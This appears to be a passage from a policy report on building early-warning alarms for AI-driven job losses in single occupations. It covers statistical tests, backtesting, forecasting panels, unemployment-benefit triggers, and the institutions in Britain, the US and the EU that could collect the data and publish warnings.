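Both tests work better on the difference between an occupation and its comparison group. If the replacement rate falls by 12 points for customer service agents and by 7 points for similar workers whom AI barely affects, only the extra 5 points should count towards an alarm. But if both rates vary independently with a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference is noisier, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. The difference is much steadier when the two groups' rates usually rise and fall together.

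A comparison group controls only for causes that affect both groups equally. For example, the later unemployment records that Frank and colleagues studied suggest that higher interest rates hurt exposed occupations more than others. Before relying on a pair of groups, a monitor should check how the gap between them changed when rates rose in the past.

Recessions will make this harder. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs found companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, a monitor who dismissed every alarm during a recession as cyclical would miss the event the system was built to detect. The extra fall in exposed occupations would still be visible, though the recession might cause some of it.

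A useful check is to run the alarm on occupations that AI can hardly affect. If it goes off as often for roofers as for bookkeepers, it is not measuring automation. Frank and colleagues did something similar with career profiles. They found that graduates of 2021 and 2022 had got fewer of the jobs most exposed to AI, but found no significant shortfall in the least exposed jobs.

When an alarm stays silent, readers need to know how large an effect it could have missed. For a comparison of unemployment between two groups in a survey, the smallest difference that a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

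2.8 × √( p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p is the usual unemployment rate, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people surveyed in each group. With a rate of 4% and 1,000 people in each group, the smallest detectable difference is about 2.5 percentage points. With 10,000 in each, it is 0.8 points. Anthropic's March comparison of the most exposed workers with unexposed ones could detect a difference of about one point. A report of "no effect" should always include the smallest detectable difference, because otherwise readers may not realize that the sample was too small to detect an effect.

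### Backtesting on data as first published

A backtest runs the finished rule on past data, month by month, and records which alarms it would have raised. For each month, the monitor may use only figures that were public at the time. Agencies revise their data, sometimes for years, so today's version of an old series is cleaner than the one a forecaster could have seen. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps earlier versions of many US series. Few such archives exist for AI use and spending, so a monitor should save every release from now on.

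Exposure scores have the same problem. Frank, Ahn and Moro applied every score, including the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues that did not exist until 2023, to the whole decade. That was reasonable for a study of which scores fit the data, but a backtest that did the same would use information that was not yet available. Using Kogan and colleagues' list of breakthrough patents would also cause this problem, because the list depends on later patents.

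Few occupations have collapsed because of AI, so a backtest also needs older cases. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, quotes a forecaster who points out that US employment of photographic process workers fell by half between 2010 and 2015, when their technology was already nearly obsolete. That decline, about 13% a year, might never have counted as an event if the alarm were set for employment 15% below trend within 12 months, but it probably would have if the alarm were set for 25% below trend within three years. Such cases can test whether the rule detects an abrupt decline in an occupation, but not whether AI benchmarks or usage records give advance notice.

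The number of events limits what a backtest can prove. A rule that catches 6 of 8 events has a hit rate of 75%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 97%. Adding countries and decades would narrow that range. The monitor should also choose thresholds on one period and test them on a later one, because the best of 20 rules tried on the same data probably did well by luck.

The Brier score is one way to score the resulting probabilities. It is the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Giving all 400 occupations the base rate of 2% scores 0.0196. Using the single signal from the first example, which gives 25% to the 26 occupations it flags and 0.4% to the rest, scores 0.0160, or 18% better. The Brier score doesn't measure lead times, so the monitor should report those as well.

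### Forecasting panels

Past data contain no example of AI as capable as today's, so someone monitoring a sector may also want the judgement of people who follow the subject. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* combines individual forecasts of US employment and updates the result with each new one. The table shows the combined forecasts on 5 December 2026, as changes from 2025. Between 33 and 45 people contributed to each 2030 forecast.

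| | 2027 median | 2030 median | 2030, middle half of the forecast | 2035 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All employment | 0% | −0.9% | −6.2% to +3.2% | −2.2% |
| Software developers | −1.4% | −6.7% | −21.9% to +5.3% | −10.4% |
| Designers | −1.6% | −4.9% | −15.0% to +5.1% | −7.9% |
| Financial specialists | −0.4% | −3.3% | −14.3% to +4.1% | −9.7% |
| Services sales representatives | −0.5% | −2.3% | −14.9% to +6.8% | −8.8% |
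| Registered nurses | +3.5% | +7.7% | +0.3% to +17.9% | +11.8% |

The medians describe slow declines, but a warning system should give more weight to the bad outcomes. The combined forecast gives a one-in-four chance that the number of software developers will be at least 22% lower in 2030 than in 2025. If AI benchmarks stagnate, the forecasters expect total employment in 2030 to be 0.9% above its 2025 level instead of 0.9% below, which suggests that they attribute most of the expected decline to further AI progress. However, somewhat different groups of people made the two employment forecasts.

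The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a second panel's views, collected between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with good records on other subjects and 401 members of the public. The economists gave a 14% chance to rapid progress, in which AI outperforms people at many tasks by 2030 and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. If that happened, they expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% to 59.1% by 2030. They attributed about half of the long-run decline in that scenario to AI. Without assuming rapid progress, the median respondent in every group expected only small declines, in line with an ageing population.

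The survey closed before the best score on the Remote Labor Index passed 40%, so the 14% may already be too low. Its questions are also about the whole economy, so they help little in deciding whether to warn paralegals.

Employers are more optimistic. According to the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), more than 1,500 large employers in 55 economies expect 89 million more jobs by 2032, but one in seven workers risks being left behind. Employers know their own plans better than outside forecasters do, but they don't know what their competitors will do to them. A global total can also rise while whole occupations shrink.

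None of these forecasts has an accuracy record yet. The first Metaculus questions due to resolve are about 2027, and the Forecasting Research Institute says it will be able to compare its groups only over time. Combined forecasts are usually more accurate than individual ones, but a good record in predicting elections or wars may not carry over to the labour market.

A monitor can use a panel of forecasters to set the starting odds for an occupation. If the panel gives the event a 10% chance instead of the general 2%, one signal with a likelihood ratio of 16 raises the probability to 64% instead of 25%. Counting the panel afterwards as another independent signal would be a mistake, since forecasters read the same hiring data as the monitor. The panel also needs to answer the monitor's exact question. Metaculus, for example, has no question on customer service agents, and its questions cover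 changes over two years or more.

### Existing triggers and proposals for AI

If a government waits for an alarm before debating its response, it will use up much of the lead time. Recession policy offers two models for agreeing on a response in advance.

The economist Claudia Sahm devised the Sahm rule in 2019 as a trigger for automatic payments to households. It signals the start of a recession when the three-month average of the US unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. If the lowest average was 4.0%, the signal comes at 4.5%. Anyone can check the calculation, and no official has to decide whether things are bad enough. Despite its good record, the rule gave a signal in the summer of 2024 and no recession followed. Unemployment had risen partly because more people were looking for work.

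The second model is the Extended Benefits programme, which Congress created in 1970. It gives a state's unemployed workers up to 13 more weeks of benefits when unemployment is both high and rising. Under the basic trigger, claimants must make up at least 5% of the workers covered by unemployment insurance over a 13-week period, and that share must be at least 120% of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years. States may add another trigger, for total unemployment of at least 6.5% that is also at least 110% of its level in one of the two previous years. Because the triggers compare unemployment with earlier years, the extension can end when unemployment stops rising, even if it is still high.

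Anthropic (2026) says that these triggers can come late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Its policy framework, published in June, proposes automatic extensions on the same terms in every state and sets out responses to three levels of national unemployment. At about 5%, the government would expand training grants and offer wage insurance to workers who take lower-paid jobs. At about 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance and help industries with acute displacement, and Anthropic would support rules that slow displacement, provided they applied to every firm. Above historical peaks, it would consider new taxes and long-term income support. In October, Senate Democrats introduced a bill that would pay benefits for up to 52 weeks, instead of the current 26, when unemployment reaches 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost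 under new bill linked to AI fears*).

Triggers based on total unemployment would not detect the automation of a single occupation. If 15% of the 2.8 million customer service agents in the United States lost their jobs and stayed unemployed, the national rate would rise by about a quarter of a point, too little to trigger even the Sahm rule. If all of them did, the rate would rise from 4% to just under 6%, still well short of 8.5%.

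A general trigger has a great advantage because nobody has to prove that AI caused the unemployment. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* makes this kind of case for unemployment insurance, which exists in every state and responds to any shock. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* objects that the insurance is meant to replace income temporarily, not to carry workers through a permanent change in the economy. Both are right, but about different policies. Income support should depend on whether people are out of work, whatever the cause. Retraining and careers advice depend on which jobs will still exist, so they need an alarm for each occupation.

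### Matching actions to alarm levels

Cheap, reversible actions are worth taking on weak evidence, and expensive ones only on strong evidence. An action is worthwhile if the probability of the event, multiplied by the loss the action would prevent, exceeds its cost:

minimum probability = cost of action / loss prevented if the event happens

The table applies this to an occupation of 200,000 people, with invented costs and benefits.

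| Action | Cost | Loss prevented | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey the largest employers and inform applicants | $2 million | $40 million | 5% |
| Reserve training places and prepare benefit payments | $30 million | $150 million | 20% |
| Open the places and pay trainees an income | $120 million | $200 million | 60% |

In the first example, one signal gave a probability of 25%, enough to justify the first two actions. A second independent signal raised it to 84%, enough for all three, while the absence of that signal lowered it to 6%, enough only for the survey. Reserving places after every single-signal alarm would cost $780 million for 26 occupations, 20 of which would turn out not to need them, but it would prevent $900 million of losses in the other six. Whether a high false-alarm rate is acceptable therefore depends on how much the response costs.

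Brookings (2026) sorts policies for AI and work into four kinds, three of which fit these levels fairly well. "Steers" influence the choices of employers and workers, and a mild one, such as telling applicants about falling hiring, could start at the first level. "Buffers" strengthen the safety net. "Brakes" restrict automation to gain time. They need the strongest evidence because they can cost firms and their customers a great deal. The fourth kind, "shifts", covers deeper changes, which a monthly alarm should not trigger.

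Some of the harm from false alarms and misses is hard to put in dollars. A false alarm can persuade students to avoid a good occupation, as may have happened with radiology in 2016. Frank and colleagues worry that wrongly blaming AI for a weak labour market will discourage people from learning skills that still help them find work. Repeated false alarms also lead people to ignore later ones. A miss mostly hurts workers who had no time to prepare, especially the lowest-paid. Officials hear more complaints about money they visibly wasted than about help they never offered, so they may set thresholds too high.

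The monitor also needs a rule for lowering the alarm level. If an alarm ends the first time an indicator crosses back over its threshold, courses could open and close every few months. The monitor could require the running total to stay below 2 for six months before lowering the level. People who have started a course should be able to finish it even if the alarm level drops.

Legislators would have to agree on the actions and the money before anyone needs them. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 72% of economists supported a retraining programme for unemployed people from jobs at high risk of automation. They gave it only a 10% chance of becoming policy.

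### When people heed a warning

A warning can prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose a monitor gives each of ten occupations an 80% chance of a steep fall in employment. Employers respond by moving staff to other work, governments pay for training, and only four of the ten suffer the fall. The monitor did badly by the usual scoring. It may have been overconfident, or the warnings may have saved many of the jobs, and the employment figures alone are not enough to tell which.

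A warning can also help cause the automation it predicts. Applicants may avoid an occupation they hear will be automated, and employers who can't find staff then have more reason to buy AI. Managers who learn that their rivals are automating may hurry to do the same. Frank and colleagues cite one reassuring experiment, in which employers who saw evidence of what AI can do came to regard white-collar work as easier to automate but did not change their hiring plans. They expected higher productivity and more training. However, the experiment recorded only employers' plans, and a public alarm that named an occupation could have a stronger effect.

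The monitor can solve part of the problem by scoring the alarm and the response separately. Training a claims clerk for another job does not stop an insurer from automating claims. If the warning was right, employment of clerks still falls, but the clerks lose less income. The monitor can therefore judge the alarm by the fall in employment and the response by the clerks' earnings. This is harder when employers redeploy their staff. In that case, the monitor can check whether the AI system took over the work by measuring the share of cases closed without a person and the hours staff still spend on cases.

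Random assignment would give the clearest answer. A government that can afford personal letters and training places in only 50 of 100 areas could choose the 50 by lottery and still publish the alarm everywhere. If workers in the chosen areas later earn more than similar workers elsewhere, the help made a difference. If employment in the occupation falls equally in both groups of areas, the help did not change the outcome the alarm predicted. The comparison cannot measure the effect of publishing the alarm, because workers and employers in all 100 areas would have seen it.

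## Who runs the monitoring and how it connects to AI risk observatories

An early-warning system needs a body to collect the data every month, decide whether they justify a warning, and publish the result even when a minister or an AI company would rather it didn't. That body needs a mandate to warn about single occupations, access to payroll and AI usage records, protection from political pressure, and the ability to publish within weeks. No public body in Britain, the United States or the European Union yet has all four.

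### Britain's AI Economics Institute

Britain has come closest to this kind of monitoring. In January 2026 it launched the AI and the Future of Work Unit to monitor AI's effects on jobs and give ministers timely advice on when to introduce new policies, according to *DSIT Announcement* (2026) by the Institute for the Future of Work. The institute, a research group, had recommended such a unit. Markson reports in *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched* (2026) that the unit's expert panel included people from business and trade unions.

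Hansard's *AI* (2026) records a government whip, Lord Leong, telling the House of Lords in February that the unit monitored the labour market "in real time". That description was generous, given that the UK government had admitted a month earlier, in its assessment of AI capabilities, that the evidence did not yet answer many of the most important policy questions. The government also said there that it had set up the unit partly to get better data.

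On 8 June the government merged the unit into a new AI Economics Institute, which the Treasury and the science and technology department run jointly. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) describes the institute as a research body that does not set policy and can recruit specialists from outside the civil service. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, chairs it. The institute also studies productivity, growth, trade and competition, so job losses in one occupation are a small part of its remit.

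The UK government's prospectus, *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), promises regular indicators and "cross-government dashboards", but only "selected analysis" for the public. A dashboard that only officials can see might help them prepare benefit payments, but it would not warn a claims clerk whose job is at risk.

The institute took over the unit's access to LinkedIn data, which show job changes and skills. It also has a joint statement with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, who agreed to share insights about AI use in Britain and to join a working group. The statement refers to building on data the companies already publish, and does not oblige them to hand over any particular records.

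The third arrangement, the UK government's *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026), has 37 signatories. They include large employers such as BT, HSBC and NatWest, and companies that sell AI, such as Microsoft and Salesforce. They promise to share aggregated data on how they use AI, but each decides what to provide. Aggregation protects business secrets but prevents the institute from checking whether the firms that automated most then hired least. The signatories agreed to review progress after six months, so the review is due this month.

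Payroll records could help fill that gap, although they do not record occupation. Employers report each payday's wages to HMRC, the tax authority, and the institute plans to explore what data HMRC and the Office for National Statistics could make available. The institute could use payroll records to see that an insurer's workforce had shrunk, but not whether the people who left were claims clerks.

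### The gaps in American data

The United States collects much more data, but in incompatible datasets. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) reviews the federal sources one by one. The table shows those most useful for an occupation alarm.

| Source | Frequency | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Household survey behind the unemployment rate | Monthly | Too small to follow most single occupations |
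| Wage records linked to employers | Quarterly, 4–6 months late | No occupation |
| Survey of employment and pay by occupation | Yearly | No independent contractors |
| Survey of vacancies, hires and departures | Monthly | No occupation |
| Census Bureau survey of firms' AI use | Fortnightly | Mostly yes-or-no answers, with no link to workers |

The household survey's size mainly affects how quickly it can detect a change. Suppose it reaches 50,000 people who are working or looking for work, of whom 900 are customer service agents. At an unemployment rate of 4%, 36 of those agents would be out of work, and chance alone could move that number by about 12 in either direction. Falling response rates increase this uncertainty.

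Some of the gaps would be fairly cheap to close. The Census Bureau holds both the survey of AI use and the linked wage records, but does not connect them. If it did, researchers could compare hiring at firms that adopted AI with hiring at firms that did not, as Bonin and colleagues did in Denmark. In July, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, asked senators for this link and for occupations to be added to the wage records, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). Several states already collect job titles and hours.

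O*NET also needs improvement. Each occupation's profile relies on an average of only 71 observations, some from 2006. A monitor that weights benchmark results by O*NET's tasks may therefore be using a description of how people worked in 2006.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics is moving its state figures on vacancies and hiring from monthly to yearly release, according to a Census Bureau notice that Newsroom America carried in September. A state that wanted to watch hiring in its call-centre towns would need another source of data.

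Several bills would improve monitoring. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act would require the Labor Department to monitor how workers move between jobs that AI affects, and to develop benchmarks of which tasks AI may automate. Companies could share their data voluntarily. The narrower AWARE Act would make the Bureau of Labor Statistics publish figures on AI use at work. A House committee approved it in June by 19 votes to 14, and the bureau would have 18 months after enactment to start, according to the CHRO Association's *Newly introduced bill would expand data collection on AI job impacts*. Even if Congress passed it this month, the first data might not arrive until mid-2028. Any bill not passed by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

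### The Labor Department's hub

The Labor Department is meanwhile gathering data from private companies without waiting for a law. Acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling said in Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026) that "the government does not have the data." He named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among the companies that have agreed to share theirs, and promised to publish the findings.

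These data will go into an AI Workforce Hub. The Department of Labor's *AI workforce hub* lists 41 founding partners, including the job sites Indeed and LinkedIn, the payments company Ramp, and the staffing agencies ManpowerGroup and Randstad. The agencies' data could be particularly valuable because employers can cut temporary staff before permanent jobs. But the list doesn't include Anthropic or the payroll company ADP, which have supplied some of the best evidence so far.

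The hub's timetable has slipped. FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026) reports that in April an official expected it to open within "the coming months". CDO Magazine's *Labor Department to Launch AI Workforce Hub With New Economic Data Insights* (2026) gave the same forecast in June.

Independence is a harder problem than timing. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Erika McEntarfer, and accused her without evidence of rigging job figures. Economists of both parties warned that the dismissal could damage confidence in the statistics. The Senate has since confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a long-serving economist at the bureau, as commissioner. Sonderling, whose department oversees both the bureau and the hub, has said publicly that he expects AI to assist workers and create jobs rather than cause widespread losses.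 He may be right, but officials might hesitate to publish a warning that contradicted him.

### Germany, France and the European Commission

Germany and France have older and smaller monitoring bodies. *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market* (Goodger, Valetto and Kuiper, 2026) reports that Germany's AI Observatory, part of the federal labour ministry, commissions research and develops indicators, while France's LaborIA studies how AI changes the skills and staff that employers need. Both can examine workplaces in more depth than a statistical office. But a commissioned study may take a year, and neither body was set up to monitor every occupation each month.

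The European Commission has promised a high-level expert group on AI and the labour market. The group is meant to develop long-term scenarios and identify better tools for "monitoring, early warning, foresight and anticipation". It can recommend such tools, but someone else would have to collect the data and run them.

In June 2026 the European Policy Centre and the Open Markets Institute, two think tanks, held a workshop in Brussels to decide what an EU system should measure. As Goodger and Wierzbicka describe it, economists, officials and campaigners picked four priorities:

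- changes in vacancies for junior staff
- AI exposure and adoption by occupation
- changes in the structure of firms that AI has caused
- the labour share of gross domestic product (GDP), meaning the part of national income that goes to workers

Only the first two suit an early warning for one occupation. Firms change their structure slowly, and it is hard to prove that AI caused the change. The labour share is far too broad. If 15% of America's 2.8 million customer service agents lost jobs paying $43,000 a year, their lost wages would come to about $18 billion, or 0.06% of GDP. Revisions to the GDP figures could easily hide that. The labour share is still worth tracking because a long decline would affect tax revenue and pensions.

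Goodger and Wierzbicka want a permanent unit in the European Commission's employment directorate, with live dashboards instead of occasional reports. Goodger and colleagues had earlier asked Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, to collect comparable figures from every member state each quarter. Quarterly data would be slow for an alarm but a large improvement for Europe, where national surveys may not measure the same thing. The share of firms using AI ranges from under 5% in Romania to over 40% in Denmark.

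### Choosing a host

| Host | Mandate | Data | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Economics Institute | AI's effects on the whole economy | LinkedIn, voluntary company data | Outside chair, but part of two ministries | Regular indicators planned |
| US statistical agencies | Official statistics | Surveys and wage records | Professional staff, but the president can dismiss the bureau's head | Monthly to yearly |
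| US AI Workforce Hub | AI and American workers | 41 partners | Part of the Labor Department | Not yet known |
| German and French observatories | AI and work | Mainly research projects | Close to labour ministries | Usually slow |
| University laboratory | Its own research | Whatever companies agree to supply | Free to publish, but suppliers can withdraw | Monthly at best |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab shows that a university can publish a monthly indicator before governments do. But its series depends on one payroll company's willingness to share data, and no law requires anyone to continue it.

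A statistical agency is the best publisher for the alarm. It can often require employers to answer, it already protects confidential records, and it announces its release dates in advance, so a delay before an election would be obvious. It is poorly suited to experiments because it has to keep definitions steady for years. A research body such as the AI Economics Institute could design the alarm, test it on past data and explain each result, while the agency calculated and published it under rules both had set beforehand. Ministers would decide how to respond. IFOW's *Building government capacity for the future of work* (2026) reports that Britain has had a Minister for the Future of Work since July, who could receive the warning.

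### What AI risk observatories collect

An AI risk observatory is a standing body that collects and publishes evidence on AI capabilities, incidents and harms. The best-known ones do quite different work from one another.

The AI Security Institute tests what powerful models can do, sometimes before their release. It concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and help with making weapons, but it has also studied work directly, in a randomised study of office tasks.

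The International AI Safety Report reviews published research on AI risks, including job losses, instead of running tests. A large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes it, and the second edition appeared in February 2026. Goodger and colleagues cite that edition for the finding that American and Danish data showed no clear relationship between AI exposure and total employment. Because the report is yearly, it can put labour evidence in context but cannot give early warning. For example, the Danish study that found a shortfall at small firms came out in September, so the next full edition is the first that could include it.

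The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor searches the world's news every day. Software groups the articles into events and classifies each by industry, type of harm and people affected. The OECD counts an event as an incident if AI has led to harm, and as a hazard if it plausibly could. The number of reported incidents has risen roughly in line with the number of AI-related events in the news, so the raw count is a poor measure of how dangerous AI has become.

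### How incident trackers record harm to workers

Trackers do a poor job of recording harm to workers. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) examined the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database, a separate collection of reports submitted by the public.

In the OECD monitor, Ledford found 600 American incidents from January 2023 to August 2024 that listed workers as affected, based on 6,744 news reports. The software marked 35% of these as future threats, compared with 25% of all incidents. In arts and entertainment the share was 70%, probably because of the Hollywood strikes, which got far more coverage than clerical work. An official who ranked industries by these counts would have prioritized actors over bookkeepers for help. The label "workers" also grouped people whose jobs AI might take with the engineers who build it.

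The AI Incident Database had no label for incidents involving workers, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents for terms such as "hiring" and "workplace", read the matches, and found 57 in which AI had affected people's work. The search for "unemployment" returned eight incidents, four of them relevant. Many of the 57 concerned biased recruitment software, injuries or automated shift schedules, which are real harms, but early-warning indicators of displacement need different evidence.

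Ledford concludes that neither tracker could support policy to protect workers. The data are from 2024, and the labels could have improved since. Even with better labels, a tracker would still need an event with a date, a place and somebody who was harmed. When an insurer leaves 40 clerical vacancies unfilled over a year, nothing happens on any particular day, no newspaper reports it, and the people who would have got those jobs never find out.

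Ledford suggests borrowing from epidemiology. Health agencies often estimate the toll of a flu season by comparing total deaths with the number expected at that time of year, since many death certificates don't list flu. A labour monitor does the same when it compares employment with its trend. A tracker could store these estimates in a second kind of record, with an occupation code, a start and end month, the number of missing jobs, and a grade for the evidence that AI was the cause. The record would stay open and be updated each month, like the count for an epidemic.

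### Linking capability tests to labour alarms

Labour offices and risk observatories already have a few connections, nearly all of them in Britain.

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| The AI Security Institute supports the British government's labour monitoring | Exists since the Future of Work Unit |
| One British assessment covers both AI capabilities and jobs | Published once, in January 2026 |
| The International AI Safety Report reviews labour evidence | Exists, in each full edition |
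| The AI Economics Institute, the AI Security Institute and the Bank of England build scenarios together | Planned |
| The US Labor Department develops benchmarks of task automation | In a bill |
| An EU labour unit works with the Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models | Proposed by Goodger and Wierzbicka |

None of these connects a capability test to a forecast for a named occupation, or puts an occupation alarm into a risk report by a fixed date. Fairly modest changes would make both possible.

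The capability tests come first. The AI Security Institute could carry them out, since it already has the models, computing power and staff to run agents safely. The labour office could give the institute private task sets for the 50 occupations at the top of the watch list, and get back success rates and checking times for each new model.

Nobody yet knows whether such results improve forecasts of job losses, but the two offices could find out. A panel would estimate the probability of a steep fall in employment in each occupation before seeing the test results, and again afterwards. Suppose, with invented figures, that good test results lead the panel to raise its estimate from 5% to 15% for each of 40 occupations. If employment then falls steeply in 6 of them, the revision reduces the average squared error from 0.138 to 0.128. If it falls steeply in only 2, the revision increases the error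 from 0.048 to 0.058.

When an occupation alarm goes off, the labour office would in turn send the observatory a short record of the occupation, the probability, the period and the evidence. The observatory would learn how much work firms let AI do without a person checking it, which laboratory tests can't show. For example, a sharp rise in the number of insurance claims that AI settles alone is a sign of possible job losses and of how far one faulty model's mistakes could spread.

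Each office could then use the other's results to find its own errors.

| | AI use rises and hiring falls | AI use and hiring hold steady |
|---|---|---|
| **AI passes the occupation's tests** | Displacement is plausible. Ask the largest employers for details. | The tests may be too easy, or cost, law or old software may be holding firms back. |
| **AI fails the tests** | The tests may leave out the tasks that firms automate, or hiring may have fallen for other reasons. | Test again when a stronger model appears. |

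This works only if "claims clerk" means the same thing in both offices. Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center asked the senators for standard definitions so that researchers could "compare apples to apples". Without them, the California tracker had to match occupation codes from 1991 with modern exposure scores. At a minimum, the two offices need a shared list of occupations and tasks, a shared rule for what counts as automated use, and a record of the exact version of each model tested.

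Release dates matter because what people have already read affects their judgement. Labour analysts who know that a model has just passed the bookkeeping tests will find a small dip in bookkeeping vacancies more alarming. Each office should therefore finish its figures before seeing the other's, publish on dates announced a year ahead, and then discuss any disagreements in public.

### Should one body do both jobs?

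The best practical argument for a single body is that AI companies would need only one access agreement. In Britain, a company may now deal with the AI Security Institute about testing its models and with the AI Economics Institute about usage data. Each extra agreement requires more legal work and security checks, and gives the company another chance to refuse. A small labour office might never get access to an unreleased model, whereas an institute that already tests models for security risks could add some bookkeeping tasks to its tests.

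Testing before release might give the government only a few weeks' notice of a capability jump. Retraining takes a year or more, and confidentiality terms would probably stop the government from warning anyone. But a few weeks is enough time to run a survey. If officials learn that a coming model handles insurance claims well, they can measure staffing, vacancies and AI use among insurers before the model goes on sale. Researchers rarely have such a baseline, and much of the debate over young workers has been about when a decline began.

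However, a combined body would have to choose between urgent and slow problems every week. When a new model turns out to be good at breaking into computer networks, the staff who were going to test it on payroll tasks will rightly move to security. These interruptions harm labour monitoring most, because a data series with missing months is hard to use.

A merger could also expose security testing to political disputes over jobs data. Employment figures affect elections and interest rates, so politicians attack them more often than tests of whether a model can help build a weapon. A government that came to distrust a joint body because of its job forecasts might cut its security testing as well. The combined body might also force labour data into its existing incident format, with the gaps that Ledford found.

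Two separate bodies that agree in writing to share data would keep most of the advantages. The company would sign a single access agreement naming both bodies, and each would keep its own budget, publication rights and release dates. Britain already has both bodies, so it could do this without a new law.

### When AI companies supply the data

Only AI companies can see how people use their models, and they have a stake in the results. Goodger and Wierzbicka argue that these companies gain when employers believe AI in the workplace is inevitable, and point out that the companies are hiring leading economists and publishing their own forecasts. High figures for automated work help the companies sell their products and impress investors, but also make new taxes and regulation more likely, so an outsider can't correct the figures by assuming they are always too high.

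A company can mislead without falsifying data by choosing which months to release, which products to include and how to define automation. It can also stop publishing. A company that shares data voluntarily is most likely to stop when its records start to show large job losses, which is when those records are most useful for early warning.

Even an honest company sees only its own customers. Suppose one company's automated customer service cases fall from 100 million to 70 million a month, while a competitor's rise from 20 million to 80 million. The first company's records would show a 30% fall, although the two companies together handled 25% more cases. This problem, which the British government recognises, is a good reason to ask all the large suppliers for the same counts in the same categories.

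Goodger and Wierzbicka propose a legal duty to give researchers access, so that they can compare actual use with what companies and employers report. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms. A similar rule for AI would have to protect customers, whose conversations contain medical details and business plans. Researchers could work inside a secure system, classify a random sample of conversations themselves, and take out only totals above a minimum size. If their estimate of the share of automated use differed much from the company's, both figures should be public.

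In the United States, the proposals rely more on voluntary agreement than on legal duty. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, written for the Labor Department's hub, recommends common standards under which AI developers share anonymised usage figures that researchers can link to employment and pay in each occupation. The US Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025) calls for ways to give researchers secure access to individual-level data that federal agencies hold. Researchers need the agency data to see who lost a job and the usage data to see what the AI did.

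Government surveys provide an independent check on both. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving federal survey data collection on AI's workforce impacts* argues that the great advantage of these surveys is consistency over time, and proposes adding AI questions to a new long-term survey of young Americans before interviews begin in 2027. Questions added after the first round could not capture what respondents were doing at the start.

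Until the law requires companies to supply data, governments can write better contracts. An agreement could require a company to supply the same monthly counts for five years, to run old and new methods side by side for three months after any change, and to give a year's notice before it stops supplying them. The labour office should also recalculate its alarm leaving out each company's data in turn. If the alarm for claims clerks disappears when one supplier's figures are left out, readers need to know that before they act on it.
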